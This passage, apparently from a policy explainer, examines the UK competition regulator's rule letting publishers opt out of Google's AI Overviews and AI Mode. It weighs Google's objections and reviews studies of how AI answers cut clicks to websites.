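| Total | £32 million | £111 million |

Halving the 0.2% share would halve the total. The CMA worked out what would have to happen for publishers to gain that much, rather than deriving the figure from an experiment or a forecast of how many sites would opt out. Google Search, without Discover, supplied about 28% of the news publishers' traffic, so supporting 0.2% of revenue would mean supporting about 0.7% of their visits from Google. The CMA considered this cautious, and it left out benefits it could not easily measure, such as a better-informed public, new payments from Google and stronger competition among AI assistants.

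The CMA put the direct cost to Google at no more than £40 million a year, which it regarded as a high estimate. This is above the low estimate of the benefits. The CMA also averaged costs over five years but benefits over four. Averaged over five years, the benefits are roughly £26 million to £89 million a year. To cover a cost of £40 million, the rule would have to support between 0.09% and 0.31% of publishers' revenue and the value of their content. The CMA's assumption of 0.2% is in the middle of that range, so the figures alone don't show whether the rule was worthwhile. The CMA also relied on the unmeasured benefits.

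The CMA's views on costs and benefits are also in some tension. It expected little harm to users because Google's index is so large that Google can probably find a substitute for a withheld page. But Google can then still show an AI Overview, and the publisher that opted out may not win the reader back. In that case, much of the benefit would have to come from better bargaining, better attribution or many publishers opting out together.

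Google accused the CMA of overstating the benefits of user choice. The CMA had converted a value of $7.56 over two weeks, taken from an experiment, into a benefit of £149.10 a year. Google objected that the value came from users of Microsoft's Edge browser who already preferred Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and that the CMA had ignored the choices people already had. On the publisher rule, Google instead denied that its recent changes to Search had harmed publishers, and it associated parts of the draft with "unclear and unevidenced harms".

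Google's point about existing choices may also apply to the publisher estimate. The CMA compared its rule with a future in which Google kept its old controls, although Google said on the day of the consultation that it was exploring an opt-out. If Google would have built one anyway, the rule would account for less of both the benefits and the costs. The CMA replied that a voluntary control would not resolve publishers' distrust of Google unless somebody checked that it worked.

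## Would an opt-out break Search, as Google warned?

In January, Ron Eden warned against "breaking Search" in a way that made it fragmented or confusing for users, but did not explain how an opt-out might do that. In its formal response of 25 February, Google called an opt-out from grounding in Search's AI features "achievable". It objected to the finer controls that the CMA was considering or publishers wanted: for single pages, for fine-tuning, and for training separately from grounding. Google's blog post of 18 March did not repeat the warning in its passage on the opt-out.

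An opt-out could break Search by failing technically, by making AI answers worse when good sources leave, or by giving users inconsistent results. Google confirmed to the CMA that it could build the controls, which settles most of the technical question. The CMA made a forecast about the quality of answers. Neither side has provided much evidence about inconsistent results.

### Google's case

Google describes Search as an integrated product whose features compete for space on the results page and change all the time. It also told the CMA that AI Overviews and AI Mode were "increasingly functioning as a unified experience". On this view, every extra opt-out control for publishers commits Google to a division between features that it may soon want to change.

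The features share models as well, which is why Google warned that a site refusing fine-tuning might rank lower in ordinary results.

With page-level controls, Google may have to fetch a page again to find out that its owner has changed a setting. Google said that if publishers kept switching pages in and out, it would have to keep re-crawling them. It said this would cost both Google and the publishers money and give users a fragmented and inconsistent service.

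Google also opposed splitting Google-Extended, which covers products outside Search, into separate settings for training and grounding. Sites could then accept grounding, which can bring them visitors, and refuse the training that makes the products possible. Google called this "a free-rider's charter". All these duties would apply only to Google, while its AI competitors could keep using the same web pages without them.

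Auer and Oliveira Neto (2026), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, supported Google. They argue that if a regulator wrongly restricts a useful product, the loss can last because companies invest elsewhere, whereas new competitors may wear down a monopoly that a regulator wrongly leaves alone.

Auer and Oliveira Neto add that even a small slowdown in innovation is harmful. They cite John Yun's calculation that a technology growing by 30% a year reaches nearly 14 times its original size in ten years, but only a little over nine times at 25%. The calculation illustrates compounding well, but it is not evidence that a publisher opt-out would slow Search by five percentage points a year, or at all.

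### Can Google build the controls?

The CMA replied that it had seen no evidence that page-level controls would require more crawling, and that Google already offered similar settings for single pages, such as the nosnippet tag. Guardian Media Group and the News Media Association, which represents British news publishers, told the CMA that Google could also add the new control as a tag.

Google gave no figure for the extra crawling in its published objection. It also assumed that publishers would change their settings constantly, but most would have little reason to. A newspaper that wants to withhold its subscriber articles can tag each one on publication, and Googlebot would read the tag on a visit it has to make anyway.

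The objection is stronger when a publisher wants a change to take effect quickly. A newspaper might withhold an exclusive story from AI answers for one day and then want it included. If the newspaper used a page tag, Google would have to re-crawl the page promptly to detect the change. This may be why Google told the CMA that requiring page-level controls to be automatable, interoperable or fast-acting would be disproportionate, even after confirming that the controls themselves were feasible. The CMA required the controls to be "effective and efficient" and planned to discuss the details with Google, so Google could raise the re-crawling objection again.

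The CMA gave Google the nine months it said it needed for page-level controls. Google also worried that the industry might adopt a different standard for expressing the same choices, which it said would harm both Google and publishers. The CMA said it would consider changing the rule if another standard emerged, taking into account the burden of complying with both.

Google changed its position more on fine-tuning. In February, it listed training and fine-tuning controls for Search's AI features among the "unworkable alternatives" that it said the CMA had been right not to pursue. Google later confirmed to the CMA that it could exclude content withheld through Google-Extended from further fine-tuning, at least for models used only to write responses in those features. It could not remove content from models already trained on it. Google also said it did not expect to need an additional control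 to comply.

Limiting the training opt-out to models that only write responses avoids much of the ranking problem. Google can still train its ranking models on the pages of a site that opts out, so those models should be able to assess the site as well as before. DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, and Guardian Media Group had argued that Google's systems for ranking and for writing answers were already separate.

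But the same limit may leave a gap, because Google's confirmation does not cover any model it uses for both jobs. The further Google integrates Search, the more such models it may have.

The CMA concluded that the risk to ranking could be reduced, and that the benefits of a fine-tuning control exceeded the costs in any event. It removed some of its reasoning on costs from the published decision, so outsiders can't fully check this conclusion.

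The CMA also inferred from Google's March announcement that building the required controls was unlikely to be very onerous. That inference is reasonable for a site-wide switch, which Google had said it was developing. The announcement is weaker evidence about page-level controls, which Google had not announced and had opposed.

Some of Google's supporters did not claim that an opt-out would cause Search to fail technically. The Washington-based Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026) objected that the rule reached into competitive AI markets. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, warned the CMA against locking Search into an older form. But its *Submission on Google's general search services* (2026) also supported improved publisher controls over separate crawlers, partly because such controls work largely within Google's existing systems.

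### Would the answers get worse?

An opt-out that works as intended could still leave users with worse answers. Auer and Oliveira Neto argue that if many publishers opt out, Google will have to leave large parts of the web out of its AI answers or give answers with gaps in them. Google similarly said, when discussing attribution, that opt-outs affect its ability to show AI Overviews and AI Mode, which gives it a reason to keep publishers satisfied.

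How much an opt-out affects an AI answer depends on whether Google can find the same information elsewhere. Thousands of sites explain how to remove weeds from a lawn, so few users would notice if some opted out. But only one magazine may have tested 30 lawnmowers side by side. If it opts out, an AI answer about which mower to buy might rest on weaker evidence, or repeat the magazine's findings from another site's summary.

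In June, the CMA extended the controls to cover training and fine-tuning within Search. It accepted that withdrawals could affect quality but did not expect the effects to be significant, because Google already has a large index and can pay for content it needs. The published decision includes no measurements to support this forecast. The reasoning about the index is convincing for subjects that many sites cover, but less so for original reporting, product tests and specialist data.

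The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology firms, makes a fair criticism of the CMA's earlier claim that the risk to users from withheld content was "low". Its *Response to Consultation* says that the CMA gave no evidence for the claim and did not consistently weigh the immediate harm to users against the later benefits.

But CCIA also reported that publishers at a CMA workshop on 11 February said few or none of them would use the control over time, because they want to appear in AI Overviews. If few sites leave, the answers are unlikely to get much worse, unless those sites are hard to replace. CCIA argued that even then, fragmented technology and different national rules would leave users worse off. That harm could be real, but it would come from how Google develops Search, not from missing sources.

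The CMA's position also has a problem, because the regulator hopes the opt-out will help publishers negotiate payment from Google. A publisher's threat to opt out has force only if it would hurt Google, most obviously by making its answers worse. If opting out never made any answer worse, publishers would have little to bargain with.

The CMA could still be right on both points if opt-outs hardly changed most answers but noticeably worsened those that depend on a few publishers. Those publishers would have the most bargaining power, and a small site with many substitutes would have very little. If many small sites opted out together, Google would have fewer substitutes for any of them.

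Users could also fall back on ordinary search results. Google told the CMA that it shows AI Overviews for only a minority of queries, and only when it has high confidence in the quality of the response. If withdrawals left too few good sources on a subject, Google could show the ordinary results alone, which would still include the withheld pages. Users would have to open a page to find the answer, as people in the UK did before AI Overviews launched there in September 2024. Gaps might be more noticeable in AI Mode, which is designed to give AI-written replies.

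As part of its free-rider argument, Google also says the quality of its AI products would suffer if sites accepted grounding but refused training. For products outside Search, the CMA sided with Google and kept Google-Extended as one control. The CMA had seen no evidence that splitting the control was necessary to address its concerns.

Within Search, however, a site can apparently make the choice that Google objected to, by using Google-Extended to refuse training and fine-tuning while staying in AI Overviews for grounding. This is not obviously free-riding, because the site still gives Google current pages, which it needs to ground its answers. A site that reviews cameras, for example, might welcome an answer that cites its review and links to it, but refuse to let a model absorb the review permanently without credit.

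Google's argument is stronger if most sites refuse training. One site's refusal hardly matters to a large model, but Google cannot train a good model if nearly every site refuses. CCIA played down this danger, saying that AI companies respect opt-outs voluntarily partly because models train on so much text that opt-outs have limited effect. But evidence from the US trial showed that opt-outs had removed half of the 160 billion tokens in one Google collection. Neither CCIA's claim nor that figure shows how much worse a model would become.

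Opt-outs might also help with wrong answers, at least for the publisher that opts out. The CMA suggested that publishers could use page-level controls when AI features misrepresented their work. Google replied, correctly, that its answers vary from one occasion to the next, so withdrawing one page might not fix a systematic error. If a medical charity withdraws its page on a drug, an AI Overview could still give the wrong dose from another source. But it should no longer cite the charity's page for the mistake, which may be what the charity cares about most.

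Since 17 June, when Google began acting on sites' choices, it has been able to test directly how opt-outs affect the quality of its answers. It could generate answers to the same questions with and without the withheld pages, and ask people to grade the answers without knowing which were which. Outsiders can't run this test properly because they can't put a withheld site back into Google's system.

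Google also collects ratings through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and users can mark an answer as "not factually accurate". It removed the daily number of ratings from its public response to the CMA. A rise in complaints on subjects where many good sources had opted out would be a warning sign, although changes to Google's models could also cause such a rise.

The CMA plans to monitor publishers' use of the controls, their traffic, their deals with Google, and attribution. For attribution, it may look at how many links AI answers contain and at evidence of users' trust. Trust is the closest of these measures to answer quality, but it is a poor substitute for checking accuracy because people may trust a fluent answer that is wrong.

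### Would Search become inconsistent?

Google warned in both January and February about a fragmented experience. The CMA recorded this objection in its final decision. In its reply on page-level controls, it discussed their benefits, existing settings and crawling, but did not directly address whether users would be confused.

Auer and Oliveira Neto describe a problem in which authoritative information appears as a link but is missing from the AI summary. For example, a council might withhold its page on parking fine appeals from grounding. Someone who asks Google for the appeal deadline would still see that page as the first ordinary result, but the AI Overview above it might rely on a motoring forum and give a different deadline. Page-level controls would let a publisher withhold its own page but not stop Google from answering from other pages, so Auer and Oliveira Neto overstate the effect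 when they say publishers would get a "page-by-page veto" over AI answers.

Some users will probably see such contradictions, but they were already possible before the new control. A page with nosnippet could rank first and contribute nothing directly to the AI Overview above it. AI Overviews and AI Mode could also give different answers to the same question. Google cited the variability of its answers when it argued against page-level controls. Opt-outs may add to the inconsistency, but neither Google nor the CMA published an estimate of how much.

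Auer and Oliveira Neto offer the European Union as a precedent. To comply with the Digital Markets Act, an EU law on large platforms, Google removed clickable maps and some previews from its European results. They say reports described a slower and more fragmented service, but the source they cite is Auer's own testimony to a US congressional subcommittee. The comparison is also loose, because an opt-out leaves search features in place and changes which pages Google can use in them.

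The CMA did give weight to complexity when publishers asked for separate controls over AI Overviews and AI Mode. Some publishers said that people use the two features differently. Others feared that the prominence of AI Overviews would force them to accept AI Mode as well. The CMA decided that more controls could be too complicated and make meaningful choices harder for publishers. A single control also prevents a site from contributing to an AI Overview and then disappearing when the user asks a follow-up question in AI Mode.

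### Heavier duties than its rivals

Google is right that the rule treats it differently from other AI developers, even for the Gemini assistant, which falls outside Google's designation. Google said that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users in 2025 and called OpenAI the clear market leader. ITIF cited a claim by OpenAI's chief financial officer that the company's share of search had doubled from about 6% to 12% in six months. That is OpenAI's own figure, given in a television interview, and it can't be compared with the CMA's figure for Google, which covers only traditional search engines.

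The CMA said it treated Google differently because of its position in search. A publisher can block OpenAI's crawler and keep its place in Google's ordinary results, but it can't block Googlebot and keep that place. The rule gives publishers roughly the choice with Google that they already have with some of its competitors. The main difference is that Google faces fines if it ignores their choices, while CCIA describes other companies' compliance as voluntary.

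Auer and Oliveira Neto would leave the matter to copyright law. They argue that if the law allows AI developers to use web pages in their answers, Google should be as free to do so as anyone else, and that if the law forbids it, courts should enforce the ban against every company. The CMA replied that its rule was independent of copyright policy, and promised to review the rule if the two produced inconsistent outcomes.

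Copyright law would apply equally to all companies, but publishers may find it hard to use their rights against Google. Two academics, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, told the CMA that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined publishers' right under the EU's copyright directive to refuse the use of their content or demand a fee. They thought an opt-out would be ineffective for the same reason and wanted mandatory licensing, so their evidence also counts against the CMA's solution.

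Auer and Oliveira Neto preferred transparency and attribution rules to an opt-out because such rules would not take content away from users. Google had objected to parts of the CMA's proposals on both transparency and attribution.

### The changes of 19 May 2026

On 19 May, two weeks before the CMA imposed its rule, Google announced changes to Search. According to the CMA, these included updates to the AI features and further integration of AI technologies such as agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks for users.

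These changes make the argument about integration more important. A single switch for AI Overviews and AI Mode becomes simpler if the two merge, but if AI-written material merges with the ordinary results, it becomes harder to separate what a site opts out of from what it stays in.

CCIA had predicted this in its consultation response. It saw no reason to expect AI Overviews to remain distinct from the rest of Search, and said any benefit of an opt-out would shrink as the distinction became less meaningful. This worry differs from Eden's. Search could keep working well while the opt-out became less useful, because ordinary results would make up less of what people see.

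CCIA also warned that the UK could end up with an outdated version of Search. If Google couldn't make a new feature comply with the CMA's rule, it would have to hold the feature back in the UK or slow its development worldwide. CCIA pointed out that AI Overviews had already arrived late in some European countries.

Google has avoided that choice for the site-wide control by offering the control worldwide, although the rule covers only AI output shown to users in the UK. The prospect of the rule also did not stop Google from announcing the May changes. This is only modest evidence against CCIA's warning, because a site-wide switch is an easier test than a future feature that mixes AI text with ordinary results.

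The CMA expects Google to extend the controls to new AI services and features during development as well as at release. This matters because Google may train a model on publishers' pages long before the public can use it. The CMA also said it would monitor the May changes and the growing use of AI agents, and propose further measures if necessary to ensure "a fair exchange of value" between Google and publishers. Some respondents had already told the CMA that AI Overviews were so prominent, and users so reliant on them, that publishers might feel unable to opt out.

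## Do AI answers take visitors away from websites?

AI answers do take visitors away from websites on the searches where they appear. In one randomised experiment, AI Overviews cut clicks to other websites by almost 40% on those searches. The effect on a site's total visits is smaller, because many searches show no AI Overview and people also reach sites in other ways. Nobody has run a similar experiment on what happens when a single site opts out.

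Much of this evidence is recent. When Judge Mehta declined to give US publishers an opt-out in September 2025, he wrote that the court had heard "no testimony from a single publisher". Radsch (2026) quotes that passage in *No Cure Without Evidence?* and argues that the evidence now exists. Radsch works for the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, but the claim is largely right about AI Overviews. There is less evidence about AI Mode.

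### What people click

In March 2025, the Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through an app they had agreed to install. Its report *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 different Google searches, 18% of which produced an AI summary. When a results page had a summary, people clicked an ordinary result in 8% of visits and a link inside the summary in 1%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

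Searches without a summary led to 150 clicks per 1,000 searches. Searches with one led to 90, of which 80 were on ordinary results and 10 were on links in the summary. The summary's links therefore made up for about a seventh of the 70 missing clicks on ordinary results. People were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing a summary (26% of visits, against 16% without one). Some had presumably found their answer, and others may have given up.

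These figures don't prove that the summaries caused the difference, because Google shows summaries more often for some kinds of search than others. In Pew's data, 8% of searches with one or two words produced a summary, compared with 53% of searches with ten words or more and 60% of those that began with a question word. Someone who types a shop's name wants to visit its site and will probably click, while someone who asks how many ounces are in a pound might not have clicked on anything even before AI Overviews existed.

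Pew also had to infer who saw a summary. It reran the March searches in April, and Google may have shown something different the first time. If these errors were random, they would have mixed up the two groups and made the gap look smaller than it was.

Pew researchers Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later used a statistical model, in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, to adjust for query length, whether the query was a question, whether it contained both a noun and a verb, and how often each person tended to click. For short queries that were neither questions nor sentences, the odds of a click were still about half as high when a summary appeared.

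This makes the wording of searches a less likely explanation for the gap, but wording is a poor guide to what people want. "Peru capital" and "Peru hotels" count as the same kind of search in this model, though only the first has a one-word answer. Chapekis and colleagues therefore say they can't make causal claims.

### Experiments that hide the AI answer

Hiding AI Overviews from randomly chosen people avoids this problem. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer. Each person installed a browser extension that recorded their searches and clicks for two weeks in January and February 2026.

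The extension left Google unchanged for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview as the page loaded and moved the other results up to fill the space. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched. More than 95% of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they are unlikely to have changed their behaviour to suit the researchers.

The extension also detected when Google had been going to show an AI Overview, which happened in about 42% of searches. Agarwal and Sen could therefore compare the same kind of search with and without one. These are the clicks to other websites per 1,000 searches:

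| Type of search | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| With an AI Overview | 380 | 610 |
| With an AI Overview at the top | 320 | 600 |
| With an AI Overview lower down | 680 | 690 |
| Without an AI Overview | 630 | 660 |
| All searches | 520 | 640 |

On searches with an AI Overview, people who saw it clicked 38% less. They clicked nothing in 72% of these searches, compared with 54% when the extension hid the AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen revised the paper in June, and PPC Land reports the new estimates as a 39.8% fall in clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without any. On searches with no AI Overview to hide, the small difference between the groups could easily be chance, as one would expect if AI Overviews caused the fall in clicks.

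Pew's figures of 90 and 150 clicks also amount to a 40% difference. The match may be partly luck. Agarwal and Sen counted every click to another site, whereas Pew looked only at the next page a person visited, so their click counts differ widely. But the match suggests that the choice of searches was not the main reason for the gap Pew found.

Across all searches, the loss was about 19%. Part of that comes from the unexplained difference on searches without an AI Overview, so the true loss may be a little lower.

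Nearly all of the drop in clicks came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. Moving them lower might not restore the clicks, because Google chooses the position and may use the top for questions that a summary answers well.

If AI Overviews made people search more often, the extra searches could make up for fewer clicks per search. Agarwal and Sen found no clear difference in the number of searches, but their estimate is imprecise. People with AI Overviews made about 98 searches each in two weeks, and the data are compatible with anything from 12 fewer to 22 more than people without them. Total clicks are more informative because they include clicks from any extra searches. On searches that triggered an AI Overview, people who saw the overviews made about 16 clicks each over the two weeks, while people who didn't made between 23 and 24.

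All of these results come from paid volunteers using desktop computers in the United States, and Agarwal and Sen excluded people who browsed little. The percentages could differ on phones or among occasional users.

Stephanie Wang and colleagues published a similar experiment with 1,100 participants in August 2026. Removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to another website by 8.8 percentage points, according to *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"* (Lazuk, 2026). Agarwal and Sen's equivalent figure, over all searches, was ten points. Nearly the same result from two teams using different participants is stronger evidence than either experiment alone.

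Both experiments suggest that AI Mode takes more visits away from websites than AI Overviews do. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some participants could use only AI Mode, and their click-through rate fell by 18.8 percentage points, or 188 fewer searches with a click in every 1,000. *Studie* (Dobler, 2026) reports that this restriction lasted a week. Agarwal and Sen recorded a fall of ten percentage points. Their figure may be smaller because they treated a whole AI Mode conversation as one search, so a click at any stage counted.

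The AI Mode results are harder to apply to real life. Agarwal and Sen call this part of their experiment exploratory because many participants uninstalled the extension or found a way around it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, AI Mode increased the use of competing search engines by 11.2 points. Outside an experiment, people can choose AI Mode for the questions it suits, and they may have clicked less on those questions anyway.

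### Wikipedia before and after the launch

The experiments followed users for a week or two, whereas *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) followed one website, Wikipedia, for 13 months. Google made AI Overviews a standard part of Search in the United States in May 2024, but didn't begin to do so in the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of the traffic to English Wikipedia comes from the United States, while most readers of German and French Wikipedia are in Europe. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan could therefore compare roughly half a million English articles with their German versions, and do the same for French.

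In the German comparison, the average English article's monthly visits from search engines fell from 4,222 before the launch to 3,559 after it, or about 16%. The German versions, which had no AI Overviews, fell from 624 to 557, or about 11%. English articles therefore had about 5.5% fewer visits than if they had followed the German trend (84.3% ÷ 89.2% = 0.945). The comparison with French gives 4.8%. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate the loss at about 100 million visits a month.

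Most of the raw fall in English traffic therefore had other causes, such as the time of year. A publisher that compared its traffic before and after May 2024 could easily have overestimated the loss from AI Overviews by a factor of three.

The 5% figure for Wikipedia is an average that includes many people who never saw an AI Overview. If the whole loss came from American readers, it would be about 13% of their visits from search. Even these readers saw AI Overviews on only some searches, so the effect on each search that showed one could be much larger.

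It also assumes that English and German traffic would otherwise have moved together. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the fall remained statistically clear even if the two had drifted apart for other reasons by up to 40% of the largest change seen before the launch. This is reasonable evidence of a loss, but its size is less certain than the two similar percentages suggest. A comparison with Japanese articles over a shorter period gave a fall of 16.5%, though the researchers trust it less because the readership is so different.

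Google disputes the paper's method of measuring visits from search, according to Southern (2026) in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*. Some later research, including *Measuring Google AI Overviews* by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), cites an earlier version of the paper, which gave a fall of about 15%. The version of 27 October 2026 replaces that figure.

### What publishers report

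Publishers' own figures are often much worse:

- DMG Media told the CMA that click-through rates fell by as much as 89%, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*.
- The Professional Publishers Association, a British trade body, told the CMA in 2025 that many magazine brands had seen click-through rates fall by 10% to 25% in a year, even where their rankings were stable, as Digiday reported.
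- Jason Kint heads Digital Content Next, a trade body for US publishers. In a survey of its members, Kint (2025), in *Facts*, found that visits from Google Search were down by a median of 10% on the previous year, over eight weeks.
- Similarweb, a company that estimates web traffic, found that the share of news searches without a click rose from 56% to nearly 69% in the year after AI Overviews launched, according to the Columbia Journalism Review.

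Similarweb sells traffic data and was not asking a regulator for anything. DMG Media and the Professional Publishers Association had an interest in showing large losses, because they gave their figures to a regulator that was considering rules in their favour. The words "as much as" also suggest that 89% is a worst case. That interest doesn't make their figures false, and publishers can see things in their own data that outsiders can't.

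Click-through rates can also fall without a site losing any visitors. Suppose Google shows a page 10,000 times in a month and the page gets 500 clicks, a rate of 5%. If Google then also cites the page in 10,000 AI Overviews that nobody clicks on, the rate falls to 2.5%, even though the page still gets 500 clicks. Counts of visits, like Kint's, avoid this problem.

Changes other than AI Overviews may also have affected visits, such as Google's major update to its ranking system in August 2024. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) found that news publishers' direct visits, which don't involve Google, fell after May 2024 along with their visits from search. AI Overviews can't easily explain the drop in direct visits, so some readers were probably losing interest in these sites or getting their news elsewhere.

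Some people have also moved from search engines to AI assistants. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) tracked US households' desktop browsing from October 2024 to July 2025. About five to seven months after starting to use ChatGPT, households made roughly 39% fewer ordinary searches than before. ChatGPT sent people to another website in only 5.4% of sessions, compared with 31.1% of Google searches, so publishers probably regained few of the visits they lost when searches fell.

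But households chose when to start using ChatGPT, and other changes in their habits may explain part of the drop. When OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without accounts in February 2025, Shi and colleagues found no detectable overall change in ordinary searches among existing users. At its peak in their data, ChatGPT reached fewer than 8% of households in a month, so it can explain only a small part of the losses in that period, though it may matter more now.

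### Google's position

Google says that its AI features complement websites, have kept the overall traffic it sends them steady, and bring higher-quality visits. It has not published the click counts behind these claims, so nobody outside the company can check them by site or type of search. *Google's AI Overviews are hurting clicks* (2025) quotes a figure for searches rather than clicks, which chief executive Sundar Pichai gave investors in July 2025. He said that AI Overviews were producing over 10% more queries of the types that show them.

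Google's claim about steady traffic could be true without contradicting the experiments, because Google is comparing this year with last year, while the experiments compare people who see AI Overviews with people who don't. If people make 1,000 searches and click on half of them, websites get 500 visits. If the number of searches then rises by 25% while the click rate falls to 40%, websites still get 500 visits. Google's total would be stable, but it might have grown without AI Overviews. Traffic can also shift substantially between sites while the total stays the same.

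Agarwal and Sen report in the online magazine ProMarket that people who saw AI Overviews spent about as long on the sites they clicked through to, and left immediately about as often, as people who didn't see them. If Google's argument about quality were right, people who saw AI Overviews should have stayed longer. The argument is plausible in theory, because if an AI Overview satisfies people who want a quick fact, those who still click should be the ones who want to read more.

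This is good evidence against the claim that AI Overviews generally improve the quality of visits. It doesn't cover everything a publisher might mean by quality, such as whether a visitor later subscribes. Google may also have better data, since it can observe far more than a thousand people.

Agarwal and Sen also asked participants how satisfied they were with Google and how easily they found information. The answers were almost the same with and without AI Overviews. Two weeks may be too short for people to notice a small time saving, but the result makes it harder to argue that AI Overviews improve search enough to justify the lost visits.

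### Which sites lose most

The loss depends heavily on what people search for. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending US searches in March and April 2026 and found an AI Overview on 13.7% of them. The figure was 64.7% for questions and 9.5% for everything else. Suppose each AI Overview reduces clicks by 40%, and people would otherwise click equally often on all searches. Then, roughly, a site that people find only through questions would lose about 26% of its visits from Google, and a site that people find only through other searches would lose about 4%. A gardening guide could therefore lose a much larger share of its visits than a well-known shop.

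The effect also depends on whether an AI answer can replace the visit. A summary can give the boiling point of sugar syrup but can't take a hotel booking. Shi and colleagues make this distinction for ChatGPT, which sends a larger share of its visits to reference works and software tools than Google does, and a smaller share to sites funded by advertising. Ad-funded sites are also at risk from Google's AI Overviews. Xu and colleagues found display advertising on at least half of the pages that AI Overviews cited. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that an ad-funded site earns about $9 to $31 per 1,000 page views, and so loses about that much for every 1,000 lost visits.

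News publishers may be better protected on breaking stories than on explanatory articles or product guides, because Google says it holds back AI Overviews on rapidly evolving topics. AI Mode may weaken that protection, since Wang and colleagues found that it reduced clicks to news sites as well as to Wikipedia and Reddit.

Small publishers appear to have lost more visitors than large ones. Chartbeat, which measures traffic for publishers, found that visits from Google Search fell 60% at small publishers, 47% at medium-sized ones and 22% at large ones, according to AllMind AI's *Google Search referrals to the web have plummeted*, a summary of an Axios report. These figures include losses from all causes, not just AI Overviews. Large publishers may have lost less partly because more of their readers search for them by name.

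Some sites may even benefit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite research that found more comments and commenters on Reddit after AI Overviews arrived. They suggest this is because AI Overviews often link to Reddit, which doesn't usually rank near the top of ordinary results. Comments are not the same as visits, but the finding is a reason not to apply the Wikipedia result to every site.

### What happens if one site opts out?

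In Agarwal and Sen's data, the first ordinary result got about 120 clicks per 1,000 searches when an AI Overview was at the top of the page, and about 230 when they hid it. This is the effect of hiding the AI Overview, so the top-ranked site wouldn't necessarily gain the extra 110 clicks by opting out.

But Agarwal and Sen removed the whole AI Overview, while the opt-out removes only one site's text and links from it. If Google can write a similar answer from other pages, people will still see that answer above the ordinary results, and the top-ranked site will probably stay close to 120. It will also lose any visits from its link in the AI Overview. Agarwal and Sen argue in ProMarket that as long as the AI Overview is there, a publisher is unlikely to get much traffic whether it opts in or out.

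Most sites may have few visits at risk. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, links inside AI Overviews accounted for about 8% of all clicks. These links probably matter more to some sites. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to find out how much traffic it got from AI Overviews and AI Mode. The owner had to estimate this because Search Console doesn't report clicks from AI features separately. Southern also mentions a possible lift in clicks on the site's ordinary listings. One site can't show what others should expect, but a site that gets a fifth of its Google clicks from AI features risks a large loss by opting out.

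A lift of that kind would make sense. Someone who would have clicked on the site's link in the AI Overview may click on its ordinary result instead. The AI Overview may also be less useful without the site's material, giving people more reason to look further, especially if Google can't easily replace that material. If Google then showed no AI Overview at all, the site could come closer to the 230 clicks.

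Opting out is riskier for a site that ranks poorly in ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found that almost 30% of the websites cited in AI Overviews didn't appear on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. If one of these sites opts out, it disappears from the page that most people see. In AI Mode, this happens to any site that opts out.

Publishers could see a better outcome if many sites on the same subject opted out together. None of these studies tested that either, so they can't confirm the CMA's assumption that its rule would support 0.2% of publishers' digital revenue. Page-level controls will allow a better test. A large publisher could withhold a random half of its articles from AI answers and compare how many visits each half gets from Google.

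## How did publishers and search specialists react?

Publishers and search specialists both welcomed the prospect of an opt-out. Many news publishers wanted the power to refuse so that they could bargain with Google, but many specialists in search engine optimisation (SEO), who help sites rank well and attract visitors, worried about what a site would lose by opting out.

Barry Schwartz, a search trade journalist, reacted on the day of the announcement in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Exploring Ways To Allow Sites To Opt Out Of AI Overviews* (2026). He looked forward to site owners having more control, but recalled that Google had considered other designs before and "went with the least helpful option". Sajeeda Merali, chief executive of the Professional Publishers Association (PPA), said publishers wanted proof, proper checks and rules that were enforceable in practice. The PPA later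 said its more than 200 members broadly supported the CMA's proposals but were cautious about whether they would work.

Publishers set out their detailed demands in responses to the CMA's consultation. DMG Media's *CMA proposed conduct requirements in respect of Google’s general search services* has the longest list, which overlaps with Guardian Media Group's *GMG response* and the responses of the News Media Association, the Financial Times and the BBC. All five wanted separate choices over training, fine-tuning and grounding, and most also wanted Google to use a separate crawler for AI. Only DMG Media and Guardian Media Group wanted Google to get consent first.

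This agreement is not fully independent. The Guardian and the Financial Times belong to the News Media Association, and the Financial Times repeats parts of the association's response almost word for word.

### Consent before use

DMG Media wanted Google to leave every site out of its AI services until the site's owner opted in. It suggested a consent banner that would appear when a publisher opened Search Console, and compared this to the consent publishers must get from their readers under data protection law. Guardian Media Group proposed something similar, with a separate switch for each service.

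One argument for opt-in is that publishers never agreed to this use of their pages. News Media Europe (2026), a trade body in Brussels, called their position "compelled consent", because a site that wants to appear in Search has to let Google crawl it. Guardian Media Group said it let search engines crawl its pages only to list them in ordinary results. The Guardian has no paywall, but the company said using its articles for any other purpose required a licence.

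The other argument for opt-in is that it would give sites more bargaining power. Many site owners never change a default setting, so with an opt-out, Google keeps the pages of everyone who hasn't heard of the control and can use them to replace the pages of those who leave. With opt-in, Google would have to persuade sites to join.

The News Media Association saw the same problem but proposed a milder solution, a simple "Publisher Choice Tool" in Search Console with repeated reminders from Google. It was mainly concerned about small local papers, which may produce valuable original reporting but have nobody who knows how to edit robots.txt.

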